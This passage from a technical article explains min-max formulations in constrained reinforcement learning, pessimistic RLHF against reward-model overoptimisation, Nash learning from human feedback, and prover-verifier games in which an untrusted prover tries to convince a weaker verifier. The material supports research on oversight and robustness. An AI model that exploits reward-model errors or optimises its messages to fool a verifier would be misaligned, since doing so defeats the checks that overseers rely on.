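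Their counterexample has two rooms. The agent starts in room 0, where it earns a reward of 1 per step, but it must also visit room 1 often enough. Each attempt to leave room 0 fails with an unknown probability p between 1/4 and 3/4, while the agent always returns from room 1. The reward is lowest at p = 1/4, because the agent then leaves room 0 most often, and visits to room 1 are fewest at p = 3/4.

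Suppose the discount factor is 1/2 and the discounted total of visits must be at least 2/17. The best policy tries to leave half the time and guarantees a reward of 1.684. The dual value is 1.711, a gap of 0.027. The agent could reach 1.711 by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, which would make it always try to leave (with probability 9/17) or never try (with probability 8/17). If p were known, a single policy could reproduce the coin's average occupancy measure. Here, no policy that only sets a probability of trying to leave can reproduce it for both p = 1/4 and p = 3/4.

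Ma and colleagues avoid exchanging min and max. Their algorithm improves the policy on whichever constraint it currently violates, and on the main reward once the constraints hold. They point out that a duality gap invalidates the usual argument for dual methods but doesn't prove that these methods must fail.

### Fine-tuning against an uncertain reward

A reward model can be badly wrong about answers that its training data hardly cover, and fine-tuning tends to find exactly those answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, guard against this by choosing a policy that does well under the least favourable reward that still fits the data. With some constants simplified, their payoff is

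φ(π, r) = average of r over π's answers − average of r over baseline answers − β × KL(π, π_ref) + w × D(r).

D(r) is large when the reward r fits the human comparisons badly, and w sets the weight of this misfit. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. The policy should be safe against every plausible reward, so it is chosen before the reward, and the problem is max over π of min over r.

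Solved in that order, every update of the policy would require a search for the worst reward. Liu and colleagues swap the order and then remove the policy from the problem:

1. *Exchange.* Solve min over r of max over π instead.
2. *Solve the inner problem.* For a given r, the best policy π_r is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), just as in constrained alignment.
3. *Turn the formula round.* It implies r = β log(π_r/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels wherever only differences between rewards matter.
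4. *Substitute.* Apart from a constant, the payoff becomes −β times the average of log π_r over the baseline answers, plus w × D, with D now written in terms of π_r.

The adversarial game is now a single minimisation over policies, and its objective has two terms. The D term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that fine-tunes on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the baseline answers, and Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the data as that baseline.

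Only Step 1 needs an assumption about the set of rewards. The set must be compact, and for any two rewards in it and any weights, it must contain a third reward whose payoff is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy. A convex set meets the second condition because φ is convex in r. The policy must also be free to take any distribution. Under these conditions the min-max and max-min values are equal, and since the KL penalty makes the best response to each reward unique, π_r solves the original problem.

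A small example shows why the third reward matters. Suppose the data don't show whether answer A or answer B is better, and the reference and the baseline both give each answer half the time. One candidate reward gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other does the reverse. In the original order with β = 0.5, the best policy also gives each answer half the time, and the value is 0. In the swapped order, the min player must choose one of the two rewards first. If it chooses the one that favors A, the policy answers A 88% of the time, and the value is 0.22. If the other reward is the true one, this policy gets an average reward of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the half-and-half policy. Adding the average of the two rewards, which gives 1/2 to each answer, makes the two values equal, because the min player then chooses that reward and the policy stays at half and half.

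In practice, step 3 defines the reward only as a function of the network's weights, and the rewards that a network of fixed size can represent don't generally form a convex set. So although the theorem explains where the extra term comes from, it doesn't prove that a particular fine-tuned network is the cautious one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model gives each answer a number, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle, such as when 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the reward and trains on the preferences directly. The payoff P(π, π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. The max player chooses π and the min player chooses π′.

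This payoff is linear in each policy, and the set of all distributions over answers is convex. If there are finitely many possible answers, the two values are therefore equal by von Neumann's theorem. Their common value is 1/2, because the players have the same options and P(π′, π) = 1 − P(π, π′). In the example, giving each answer a third of the time achieves 1/2 against every opponent. Munos and colleagues also penalise both policies for moving away from a reference model. This makes the solution unique, and their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to it when the policy is a table of probabilities.

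If both players must choose from the policies that one network can represent, the symmetry remains but the convexity may not. The min-max value is then 1 minus the max-min value, so

gap = 1 − 2 × (max-min value).

For instance, suppose both models always give their most likely answer. Any answer the max player commits to loses to some other answer 70% of the time. The max-min value is 0.3, the min-max value is 0.7 and the gap is 0.4.

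Language models normally sample their answers, so they already play mixed strategies and this extreme case doesn't arise. A small network may still be unable to match an average of two of its own policies on every prompt at once. If it can always match such an average to within ν in the probability of any set of answers, it can guarantee a win rate of at least 1/2 − ν against any policy the same network can represent, and the min-max and max-min values differ by at most 2ν. With ν = 0.01, the order of play could change the win rate by at most two percentage points.

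### When the verifier should go first

In a prover-verifier game, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for making the verifier answer "yes", whatever the truth. When the right answer is "yes", both players are rewarded for the same answer, so the game isn't zero-sum and no minimax theorem lets us exchange the order.

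Suppose the answer is "yes" 60% of the time, and the prover can produce a valid proof only in those cases. The verifier can check a proof but can't find one.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to answering "yes" only when it sees a valid proof. The prover's best response is to send a proof whenever one exists, so the verifier is always right. If the prover moves first, it can commit to never sending anything. The verifier then has no information, so its best response is to answer "yes" every time, which is right in 60% of cases. The prover gets a "yes" every time instead of 60% of the time. Each player does better by going first, as the firm in Yu's market did.

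Both outcomes are equilibria if the players choose at the same time. When the prover sends nothing, the verifier can't gain by checking proofs, and when the verifier says "yes" regardless, the prover can't gain by sending them. Training with simultaneous updates could therefore settle at either one. Anil and colleagues analyze several versions of the game and likewise conclude that letting the verifier lead, but not the prover, gives the reliable equilibria.

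Making the game zero-sum would remove the dependence on order, but it would also remove the benefit of having a prover. A prover rewarded only when the verifier is wrong would never send a proof, and the verifier would be right 60% of the time whichever player moved first.

In experiments on two algorithmic tasks, Anil and colleagues trained verifiers that learned to use the prover's messages reliably. They then froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to convince it, and the verifier remained robust. This is the right test for a verifier that must commit first, because the prover responds to the finished network.
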